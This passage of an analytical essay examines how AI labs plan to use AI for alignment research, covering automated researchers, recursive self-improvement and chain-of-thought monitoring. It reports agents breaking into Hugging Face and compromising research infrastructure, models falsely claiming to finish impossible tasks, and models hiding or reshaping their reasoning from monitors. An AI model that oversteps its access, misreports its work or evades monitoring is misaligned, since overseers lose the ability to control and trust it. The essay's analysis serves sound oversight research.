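Shah gave a related explanation before Google published these figures. He distinguished AI as a tool, which makes researchers more productive, from AI as a growing population of researchers that come up with their own ideas. Even a superhuman coder has ideas only about coding, which is one part of AI research. Computer-aided design was a huge improvement over drawing circuits by hand, but it didn't set off explosive growth. Shah thinks most AI progress still comes from AI as a tool.

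Shah also expects the first automated researchers to be expensive and inefficient, so years rather than months would pass between the first automation and a full intelligence explosion. As evidence that progress was still steady, he cited work with Epoch AI that combined benchmark scores since 2020 into a single measure of capability. He said this in December 2025, before most of the rise in AI-written code that Google recorded in 2026.

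### Does Kavukcuoglu contradict the audit?

In an interview published by the *Financial Times* on November 29, 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to give a very different picture. He credited recursive self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains in ability and its faster release schedule. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the term "recursive self-improvement". Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, defines it as techniques that let AI systems contribute to improving later versions of themselves. A model that writes some of its successor's code meets that definition. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu called the approach a major factor but didn't claim that the process runs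 on its own. Kavukcuoglu also said that Google would keep human oversight.

Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models. This goes beyond helping a programmer, because compute for experiments is scarce and whoever controls it influences which ideas get tested. But people could still be choosing the overall direction.

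The two accounts may also use different baselines. Kavukcuoglu's claim is about how much AI contributed, while an acceleration is an increase over the previous pace. If improvements become harder to find, AI could contribute a great deal just by keeping progress at its old rate when it would otherwise have slowed.

The faster release schedule is harder to reconcile with the audit, because it is a kind of acceleration. However, the four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth of reasoning, and a company can release more variants without its best model improving any faster. The pace may also have increased after the code figures end in September, since the interview covers models released until mid-November.

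Kavukcuoglu's statement and the audit give different impressions of AI's effect, though they don't strictly contradict each other. The audit is better evidence about the overall pace because Google set out to assess that pace, whereas "a major factor" could mean almost any amount. However, Google has an interest in the audit's result, because a large acceleration would call for stronger safeguards. For Deep Alignment, the direction of the trend matters more than the exact speedup. AI involvement in Google's code changes rose sharply within five months, so it makes sense to align the next few models as if they might do much more of the research.

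### Shah on automated safety research

Shah still shares the 2025 plan's expectation that AI will speed up safety research about as much as capability research. In his argument to Wiblin, he assumes that most alignment work will consist of finding what goes wrong in current models, forecasting what will go wrong in the next few, and fixing it with ordinary machine-learning research. He also assumes that the company is willing to spend compute on this work. He accepts that safety and capability research differ considerably today but expects the differences to shrink by the time AI can automate both.

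Shah therefore sees little point in preparing in detail now. Nobody knows what automated research will look like, and he thinks it is more efficient to work on other problems and adapt when the systems arrive. This makes sense if the change takes years, as he expects, but if it takes months, the team might have to work out how to check an AI's research while already relying on it.

Shah's account of the team's main problem also raises doubt about how much automation would help. He said the team has plenty of ideas but struggles to implement them in Gemini, because each change can disturb so many other things and the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. AI researchers that mostly produced new ideas would only add to those waiting to be implemented. Tools such as the model-comparison agents might help more, since they let researchers find side effects before a change goes into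 the product.

Shah is more worried that governance will fall behind. Writing rules and building institutions takes different skills from machine learning, so an AI that excels at research might not be much help. People who work on governance may also be less willing than AI researchers to use AI to speed up their work. Shah named accelerating governance as one of the two things he would consider working on if he had to change careers.

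### No firm commitments, and no published figures

Shah opposes asking companies to commit firmly to particular safety measures, because the best measures change as researchers learn more. A few years ago, for example, people liked the idea of adding more alignment research to a model's training data so that the model could help with that research. Many would now rather filter it out, because reading about malicious AI might teach a model to act maliciously, and a misaligned model could use detailed knowledge of the safeguards to evade them. A company that had promised to add the data would be committed to a measure that now looks harmful.

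Shah would rather see people build ways for experts to oversee companies. He also advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. The companies care about safety, he says, but they are busy, so an outside researcher should explain exactly what to change and why it won't harm anything else the company needs.

The training-data example is a strong argument against promising to use a particular technique, but a much weaker one against promising resources. A company could set aside a share of its compute for AI-assisted alignment and still change how it used that compute every month. Or it could publish what it had spent without promising anything about the future.

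Google DeepMind has not published a budget or compute share for AI-assisted alignment, and it has not set a date for AI to take over any part of the work. Farquhar and Shah mention "substantial amounts of compute" for safety research in general and say that a growing share of the team's effort will go into putting its research into practice, but they give no numbers. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the company devotes enough compute to safety research, which is Shah's condition for that research to keep up.

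## OpenAI's automated researcher and its dates

OpenAI has made the kind of public commitments that Google DeepMind avoids, first about compute and later about dates. Both grew out of *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), in which OpenAI's Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu proposed training AI with human feedback, training it to help people evaluate AI, and training it to do alignment research. They knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and they thought finding one would be very difficult. They aimed instead to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. The researchers expected people to spend more and more of their time reviewing the system's work, which they believed to be substantially easier than producing it.

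In July 2023 OpenAI gave this goal to a new team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. Leike explained the plan to Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview. Within four years, the team would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and have it work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote at the time that the team had been struggling for compute. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that its allocation never came close to 20%.

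### From alignment researcher to AI researcher

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, gave new dates. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, the company planned to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028. Altman was more cautious and called both dates "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He also described the two goals as the core of the company's research program. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days. The 2028 system would consist of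 many agents, and Pachocki compared it to a whole research lab inside a data center.

The goal had changed since 2023. At that time, Leike divided an alignment researcher's work into ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as running an experiment and looking at the results, and tasks specific to alignment, such as working out which experiments would improve scalable oversight. He expected the field to automate the engineering anyway, so the Superalignment team's job was to automate the alignment-specific tasks.

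OpenAI's 2025 targets did not separate alignment research from other AI research. The company now describes an automated AI researcher that would advance both deep learning and alignment, and adds that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

This may have changed what OpenAI builds less than it seems, since Leike thought the two kinds of research had a lot in common, but it changed what the company can count as success. An AI that wrote excellent training code but had nothing useful to contribute on alignment would have been a failure for the Superalignment team, but could count as a research intern under the new targets.

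### The intern arrives on time

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, that by its own measurements it had reached the first target. It defined a research intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person "a few days". Such a system is a research assistant, since a person still chooses the task and directs the work.

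Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's researchers use coding agents. The median researcher used them only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000 worth. These amounts are based on what outside customers pay, so OpenAI's own costs may be quite different. The company counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

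By then, the agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent workday is eight hours of running time, so this is about 25 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans' total.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output for every human day, but the figure counts agents' running time, which is an input. An agent that spends eight hours pursuing a mistake adds as much to the total as one that spends them finding an important bug. The figure could also understate output, because an agent may finish in an hour what would take a person all day.

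Other measures come closer to output. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI points out that its compute had also grown. Researchers posted fewer requests in a main internal channel for technical help, and one support team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. This decline in requests for help is modest but fairly convincing evidence that agents have taken over a real part of the work, since nobody had a reason to stop asking for help just to make the numbers look good.

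OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This is compatible with the definition, which allows for human direction, but it shows that the intern needed a person available to intervene on tasks much shorter than "a few days".

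OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. The agents produced more in every category than in January, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring experiments. But high-level planning remained a very small share of the text they generated.

That share would probably be small even if agents did plan a lot, because the decision to drop a project may take one sentence while its code takes thousands of lines. OpenAI provides better evidence by stating directly that people still choose what to research and which results to follow up, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system.

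### What had changed by November

OpenAI followed this on November 18 with a second *Research acceleration* (2026) report, subtitled "The jagged frontier". The table below compares its main results, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), with earlier figures.

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median agent use per researcher per day | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
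| Agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
| Success without help, tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success without help, tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

The median researcher's use had quadrupled in about two months, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the highest daily bills at $23,000. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, while the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much. Some of the growth therefore reflects employees across the company delegating more to AI.

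The success rates are more informative, but part of the improvement may come from people learning which tasks to hand over. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed. The average also combines very different rates for different tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

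Even by the October figures, unassisted agents are far from reliable on multi-day work. Suppose a three-day project consists of three tasks that each take four to eight hours, and an agent succeeds at each one 35% of the time, independently. It would complete all three without help only about 4% of the time. Real projects don't divide so neatly, and a supervisor who corrects mistakes early could raise the rate a lot. But the low unassisted rate helps explain why OpenAI's claim is about an intern under direction.

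The researchers' opinions were mixed. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Yet researchers complained in interviews about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. When OpenAI asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with those ideas. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

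The Codex example, which comes from research on making models more capable, is the clearest sign in either report that agents have begun to go beyond the intern's role.

### How much of this was alignment research?

OpenAI's September report doesn't separate alignment research from other research. Epoch AI's scheme sorts work by phase, so code for a safety test and code for a faster training method both count as building. The spending figures cover the whole research organization.

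The September success rates also leave out many of the tasks that make alignment difficult. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could establish the correct outcome, and excluded those where the classifier was uncertain. This is a sensible way to avoid guessing, but it means the rates mostly describe what Bowkis and colleagues call crisp tasks and reveal little about fuzzy ones.

Alignment researchers also write code and monitor experiments, so they presumably benefit from the same agents. In Leike's terms, OpenAI has good evidence of progress on the first group of tasks and almost none on the second. It could get more evidence on the second by reporting the success rate for its alignment researchers separately, or by running an experiment like Anthropic's, in which agents tried to fix ten known alignment failures.

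Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI chose the goal of building the intern, defined it, measured it and announced that it had been met. The standard of tasks lasting a few days had appeared in Heaven's article six months earlier, so the company didn't invent an easy definition at the last minute. The bigger problem is that the definition doesn't say how often the system has to succeed. An agent that completes a three-day task only one time in ten could qualify.

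An outside evaluation could settle some of this, though not easily. The independent evaluator METR assessed the pace of AI research at Anthropic and estimated that benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But The Rundown AI notes that this wasn't a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

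To OpenAI's credit, it published several figures that weaken its own headline, including the frequent interventions and the lack of planning. It also argues that the law should require AI companies, including OpenAI, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Whether OpenAI meets its March 2028 goal will be harder to judge, because the September report describes the automated AI researcher only as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision, with no measurable standard.

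### Pachocki's argument for automating alignment research

OpenAI published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) on the same day as the September report. In the essay, its chief scientist explains why he wants an automated researcher. He starts from the expectation, based on internal results that the essay doesn't describe, that AI progress will continue at its recent speed and lead into recursive self-improvement. He expects the systems of the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as recent ones and to contribute increasingly to their own development.

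The next premise is that alignment depends on generalization, or how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, whether an AI tries to do what people ask, from value alignment, whether it holds to good principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict. He considers value alignment more important in the long term. More capable models work in settings less and less like their training, so developers need to know that the models' values will carry over to those settings.

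Current training methods don't guarantee this. One method has an AI check a model's actions against written principles and rewards the model for following them. It works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they kept to a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of other values they had learned in different settings. The other method trains the model on data that encourages good character. Enough later training on very hard goals can undo this, because the model learns to distort its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

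With a theory of generalization, developers could predict when a model's values will carry over to new situations. Pachocki writes that no satisfactory theory exists and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". Until they do, developers have to observe how each model behaves. He therefore thinks the ability to test alignment methods is arguably more important at present than the methods themselves.

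OpenAI's main tool for this is monitoring a model's chain of thought. The company rewards the results of the reasoning but tries not to train on the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary it wants to preserve.
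- Models are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning.
- Models can do much more without writing any reasoning down.

Pachocki hopes to improve readability and to train monitors that can directly access a model's internal activity. He doesn't predict how long monitoring will stay useful, but his evidence from OpenAI's newest models makes Shah's estimate of four or five years look less reliable.

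Pachocki's last premise is that progress on alignment has usually come together with progress on AI in general. RLHF was essential to the first AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only when models learned to reason in writing. He concludes from this that developers must direct automated research at finding new alignment methods and theories, and use the results to build safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) for increasingly capable models.

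Confidence in those arguments should limit how fast companies scale. Pachocki wants today's voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing them. He writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

### Does the conclusion follow?

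The premise about theory is the most important one, but it doesn't establish that developers should build stronger AI. If researchers can't understand generalization without stronger AI, that is a reason to use it on the problem once it exists, but also a reason to be careful about building it. A developer could accept every premise about alignment and still decide to stop at current models, which can already do a lot of research, and use them for alignment work for several years.

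Pachocki believes that automating research is the only way for OpenAI to remain at the frontier. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against dangerous AI built by others. Kahn calls the case for continuing circular, because its remedy for the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI.

The argument isn't circular if other developers will build dangerous systems whatever OpenAI does, since people would then need the defences anyway. But every leading company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, together they would produce the danger each wants to defend against. Pachocki seems aware of this. He says that greatly accelerating AI research may not be the right choice for the research community as a whole, which is why he asks for shared limits.

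More specifically, the plan needs AI that is strong enough to make progress on generalization while people can still monitor it, but Pachocki's own evidence is that monitoring gets weaker as models get stronger. If monitoring becomes unreliable first, people could have no good reason to trust the work of the AI that proposes a theory of generalization. OpenAI might avoid this by improving its monitors in time, or by getting useful alignment research out of weaker models. The essay offers hope for the first but no estimate of how likely it is.

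### Trusting the researcher first

Leike, Schulman and Wu had recognized a similar problem in 2022, when they listed the limitations of OpenAI's plan. They wrote that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned, in which case people wouldn't get much help from AI.

Filan put a sharper version of this objection to Leike. An automated alignment researcher has to be smart and creative, plan towards a goal and understand how AI systems go wrong, and that combination sounds dangerous in itself. If people can align such a system, it is unclear which problems are left for it to solve.

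Leike replied that an automated researcher at roughly human level needs much weaker guarantees than a superintelligence. People would align it using methods such as scalable oversight, and it would then work on aligning a slightly better version of itself. He considers it an empirical question whether a model becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. Developers can measure how well it does alignment research and compare this with how well it can deceive people or copy itself out of the company's computers.

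Leike also thought that the AI wouldn't need long-term goals. It could do many small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after reading a paper, and people could combine them. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole project, especially if AI is to do 99.9% of the work. Leike answered that developers could describe the wider aims in the prompt and train the model on a person's judgment of whether its suggestion is good, instead of waiting years to see how the project turns out.

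This resembles Google DeepMind's MONA method and has the same weakness, which is that the training is only as good as the overseer's judgement. Leike, Schulman and Wu relied on the assumption that evaluating work is easier than producing it, which is most doubtful for fuzzy research questions.

OpenAI's mathematical work shows that even precise results can need a lot of checking. On October 6, 2026, the company released a large set of results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day after a sign error undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. Experts can agree on a wrong sign in a proof within a day, but an alignment paper that draws the wrong conclusion from a sound experiment might go unchallenged for much longer.

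Some of the reassurances in OpenAI's 2022 plan look weaker now. The plan said that language models by default aren't independent agents and don't pursue goals of their own, and that alignment research doesn't require unrestricted internet access. OpenAI's research now depends on agents that work for hours at a time, and some of them compromised the company's research infrastructure in July 2026. Pachocki now expects some AI agents to pursue their own objectives.

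The change of goal has weakened another of Leike's replies. He argued that OpenAI could make an automated alignment researcher safer even if that made it less capable, because the system would only have to be useful to OpenAI and wouldn't have to compete with other companies' products. But if OpenAI also uses its AI researcher to build the next commercial model, and a rival's version is faster because it has fewer restrictions, OpenAI will be under pressure to loosen the restrictions on its own.

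### Whether alignment gains more than capabilities

The other major objection is that the plan would speed up the development of more capable AI at least as much as it speeds up alignment. In a March 2022 post quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, Leike called it plausible that a system very similar to a useful alignment researcher would accelerate AI progress more than alignment progress. People doing empirical alignment research spend most of their time on the same kind of work as other machine-learning researchers, so by the time AI contributes much to alignment, it may already be automating the rest of the field.

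A year later he gave Filan two replies. One was that large training runs take months, so people would have time to use a good alignment researcher before a much more capable model replaced it. That is true, but developers can use the same months to improve the next model. OpenAI's staff have already credited Codex with ideas for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The other reply was that far fewer people work on alignment than on capabilities, so alignment would gain more if AI helped both equally. That is true if each field gets the same amount of AI labor, but not if each researcher does. Suppose 10 people work on alignment and 100 on capabilities. If each field gets AI labor worth 100 people, the totals become 110 and 200, and alignment goes from a tenth the size of capabilities research to more than half. If each researcher instead gets AI labor worth 10 people, the totals become 110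 and 1,100, and alignment is still a tenth the size.

OpenAI's usage looks more like the second case, because individual researchers start their own agents and a larger group will tend to use more of them. The first case would require the company to reserve agents and compute for alignment. Its 2023 promise of 20% was a step in that direction, but it covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by then. If the company's total compute had since grown tenfold, the same amount would be 2% of it.

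Pachocki gives another reason to expect capabilities research to gain more. He writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. That favors capabilities research, because its goals are easier to measure.

OpenAI no longer argues that alignment will outpace capabilities. It says that it can't assume safety will keep pace, and that it doesn't yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". It now says it will slow or stop when the risk is unacceptable. It paused some training in the summer of 2026. In November, it gave its first "High" rating for self-improvement under its own safety framework, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026).

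Slowing work on one model doesn't necessarily slow the research, however. After OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August, the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but about 85% of the freed compute went to other models. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover how to use compute freed by new controls. Alignment research would be an obvious use, but OpenAI doesn't commit to it in the September report.

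## Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Chinese developers

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both explained at length how AI should help with alignment, but most of their competitors haven't. The competitors' main safety documents are frontier safety frameworks, which can be effective without describing how alignment research will be done. If a framework doesn't mention AI assistance, the company's researchers may still use plenty of it, but outsiders have no commitment or deadline to hold the company to.

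Two researchers at Meta have gone further than their company's framework. They propose that developers should prefer having people and AI do research together to automating it completely.

### Co-improvement

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) of FAIR, Meta's laboratory for fundamental AI research, argue that developers should aim for co-improvement instead of self-improving AI. Co-improvement means building AI that is good at doing research with people. People and AI would work together to choose problems, design benchmarks, think up methods, run experiments and analyse the failures.

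This approach gives AI a role between research assistant and automated researcher. The AI does more than an assistant because it helps choose the questions, but it never works on a project alone, as an automated researcher would. People and AI are also supposed to help each other, so that people become better researchers too. Weston and Foerster contrast this approach with scalable oversight, which they see as people supervising an AI.

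For alignment, people and AI would jointly develop safety methods and the written values a model should follow, then test them through the same research cycle. For example, Weston and Foerster think jailbreaks work because a model doesn't "understand" what is happening to it, so a more capable model could help people find and fix its own weaknesses. More ambitiously, they suggest that AI with superhuman ability in machine-learning theory might make provably safe AI possible.

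Weston and Foerster claim that co-improvement would be both faster and safer than full automation. On speed, they point out that AI can't yet do all of the research, and that people and AI are currently good at different things. They also argue that past leaps in AI tended to combine new data with a new method. For example, the neural network AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photos, and transformers were trained on text from the web. Each leap took a lot of effort and many dead ends, so anything that makes researchers better at finding these combinations should bring the next leap sooner.

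Models also tend to improve most at what developers train them to do, as happened with coding. Weston and Foerster therefore want benchmarks and training data for research collaboration. They accept that AI already helps researchers somewhat, but mostly as a by-product of its general ability.

The safety argument is that people who take part in every step of the research can steer it. An autonomous system told to "solve AI" might pursue a version of that goal that leaves out what people need.

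Weston and Foerster present no experiments, and the evidence on whether people add much to an AI's work is mixed. In Anthropic's trial on ten alignment failures, agents that started from a human's idea did no better than agents that didn't. In several of the rating experiments, combining people's judgements with an AI's barely improved on the AI alone. But nobody had trained those models to work well with people, as Weston and Foerster propose doing. The results give reason to doubt that collaboration will help without such training, and perhaps support trying it.

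A bigger problem is that Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, just as full automation would. They want people to remain a "necessary, but maximally augmented" part of decisions after that, but nothing in the method keeps people necessary once the AI can do the work without them. The safety benefit therefore has to come from what people learn and build into the system before then.

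### Would competitors wait for people?

The obvious objection is that competition favours full automation, because people are slow. Suppose an agent needs four hours to run an experiment and choose the next one. Working around the clock, it completes 42 experiments a week. If it has to discuss each result with a colleague who works from nine to five on weekdays before starting the next experiment, it can start experiments only at nine, one and five each weekday, for a total of 15 a week.

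Under this invented schedule, the claim about speed holds only if each of the joint team's experiments is worth at least 2.8 of the agent's. That may well be true today. OpenAI's researchers complain about their agents' poor research judgement, and a person who stops an agent from spending a week on a pointless idea saves a lot of experiments. OpenAI's current practice looks a bit like co-improvement, since people still choose what to research and which results to follow up.

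But Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more ways. As it does, a person's contribution to each experiment will be worth less, while the wait for that person stays the same. At some point a team of people and AI will be slower than AI alone. A company that keeps people involved will then be giving up speed for safety, which its rivals may decide not to do.

There are signs that this pressure already exists. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". That is one former employee's opinion, but OpenAI's goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 is consistent with it. Weston and Foerster also write that leading companies are clearly aiming for self-improving AI despite knowing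 the long-term risks.

They answer by asking the AI community to embrace co-improvement. They don't propose a rule or an agreement to stop a company from switching to full automation when that becomes faster. They don't need one while collaboration is faster, because companies will choose it out of self-interest. Once full automation is faster, co-improvement would probably need the kind of shared limits that Pachocki wants for OpenAI and its competitors.

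Even a temporary period of co-improvement could be useful. Google DeepMind's bootstrapping plan needs people to properly align at least one generation of models before they hand over the research, and a few years in which AI made people better at alignment would help them do that.

### Meta's policy goes another way

The current version of Meta's main safety document, the April 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, doesn't mention co-improvement. It contains no plan for AI to do alignment research and no date by which AI should take over any of the work. It describes automated AI research as a threat, because new capabilities could emerge faster than Meta can evaluate them.

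Meta gives AI a small role as a judging aid. It uses LlamaFirewall, an open-source security tool, to catch prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The tool checks the incoming text and audits the agent's chain of thought. Meta also plans to expand its systems for detecting signs of loss of control and to research how to keep capable models monitorable. It doesn't explain how much of this monitoring AI would do.

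Meta is unusually direct about how AI help could go wrong. It describes a scenario in which AI produces more than people can supervise, so they hand supervision to AI and gradually lose the skill to do it themselves. When the system malfunctions, nobody can intervene effectively. This is a longer-term version of what happened in the rating experiments, where people who saw an AI's answers corrected fewer of its mistakes.

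However, Meta lists this among the threats that need more research before it can assess them rigorously, so the framework sets no threshold for it. A threshold would be hard to set because companies usually test one model at a time, and people could lose their skills over many releases, none of which looks dangerous compared with the one before.

Co-improvement, which Meta's researchers have proposed, is a possible remedy for a danger that Meta's policy describes, but the policy doesn't adopt it. If AI helps its users become better researchers, they are less likely to forget how to supervise it.

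A model can also pass under Meta's framework while being far from a trustworthy research partner. Once a model has certain capabilities, such as completing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, Meta assesses its tendency to deceive or misbehave. Meta's example of an acceptable result is a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Meta may revise this figure, and it is only one part of the assessment, but 40% is a low bar for an AI whose reports on its own experiments people would have to believe.

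Meta and OpenAI also differ in how they describe their safety teams. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta listed an AI security team and a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, while OpenAI listed "Automating Alignment" among its safety teams and projects. Meta's researchers may be doing similar work under another name.

Meta's research on AI judges is much older than its current policy. Weston helped develop self-rewarding language models, which rate their own answers and learn from the ratings. In the 2025 paper, he and Foerster describe AI judges as a standard building block for leading models. They also list as an open problem how to tell whether a model's ratings of itself are reliable. So developers already use AI judges to train models, whether or not their safety policies mention it.

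### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) doesn't give AI any of the three roles in alignment, so it sets no date for AI to take one on. It describes how Microsoft looks for dangerous capabilities in its models. Microsoft first runs general benchmarks for skills such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. A model that does well enough goes through a deeper assessment, which can involve outside experts and adversarial testing. Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it can't reduce sufficiently, it will pause development and deployment until it can.

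In these assessments, AI is mainly what is being tested. For example, Microsoft may connect several copies of a model or give it extra tools to see the most it can do. An overseer could use the same arrangement to check a model's work, but Microsoft doesn't propose this.

Alignment matters most for what Microsoft calls loss of control, in which a model undermines people's ability to direct it or shut it down. Microsoft added this danger to its framework in February 2026. It describes four levels of risk in some detail for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but for loss of control it says only that it is researching how to evaluate models and how much risk to accept. Since Microsoft hasn't settled how to measure the problem, it is unlikely to have a public schedule for using AI to solve it.

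Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models, has a broader aim of building "humanist superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman introduced the term in November 2025 to describe very advanced AI that always serves people, works within limits and tends to concentrate on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. If the company sticks to this aim, its AI would have limited autonomy and would be better suited to being a judging aid or research assistant than an independent researcher. The February 2026 framework doesn't use the term or make the idea a requirement.

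Amazon's published methods also concentrate on dangerous capabilities. In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Amazon promises not to release a model that reaches a critical capability threshold unless it has appropriate safeguards. The company tests for these capabilities with both automated evaluations and ones that involve people. For its Nova 2.0 Lite model, the tests covered help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. They combined automated benchmarks, attacks by expert testers, and studies of how much the model helps people do harmful tasks.

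Amazon gives a similar account in its answers to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, through which companies report on their safety practices. Amazon mentions automated benchmarking, expert red teaming and "human-centric risk assessments".

Automated testing can mean that a program compares multiple-choice answers with an answer key, which requires no AI judge. It can also mean that an AI reads a long transcript and decides whether an agent behaved deceptively, in which case people need to know how often the AI is wrong. Amazon describes its testing too generally to show how much is of each kind. In either case, testing whether a model can help build a weapon is different from aligning it.

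### Truth-seeking at xAI

xAI, which makes the Grok models, now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX's filing for its stock offering covers the legal and regulatory risks around Grok, according to Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*. xAI still publishes safety documents under its own name. The latest, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on June 30.

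xAI writes that its work on loss of control "centers around scalable model oversight", along with training against deception and sycophancy, and testing agents in closed environments. This might mean amplified oversight, with AI as a judging aid. But xAI doesn't explain who or what does the overseeing, or how it would work for outputs that people can't judge. The phrase could equally refer to ordinary tests that run on a very large number of outputs. xAI gives no date for any larger use of AI in alignment.

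The role of AI is clearer for misuse. xAI uses classifiers to screen requests about weapons of mass destruction and mentions "state-of-the-art AI capabilities" among its tools for detecting abuse. It also writes that its models tend to refuse malicious requests even without training specifically for safety. Such refusals help prevent misuse, but they are little evidence of whether an agent would do honest research or report its own failures.

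xAI's more distinctive idea is that AI should be "maximally truth-seeking". In *Musk, Grok, and "rigorous adherence to truth"*, Marcus quotes Musk's claim that rigorous adherence to truth is the only way to build safe AI. Marcus compares this with an answer in which Grok accused Musk of casually spreading poorly sourced claims. One chatbot answer is weak evidence about Musk and a weak argument against the idea.

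An AI that cared about the truth and reported it would be a much better research assistant than current models, which sometimes claim to have completed impossible tasks. It might also be more willing to tell people that a safety method doesn't work.

But an AI could know the truth, including exactly what people want, and still pursue other goals. Truth-seeking also has to come from training, which can reward answers that only look true. Truth-seeking therefore can't replace amplified oversight or something like it, which a developer needs to make AI truthful when people can't check its answers.

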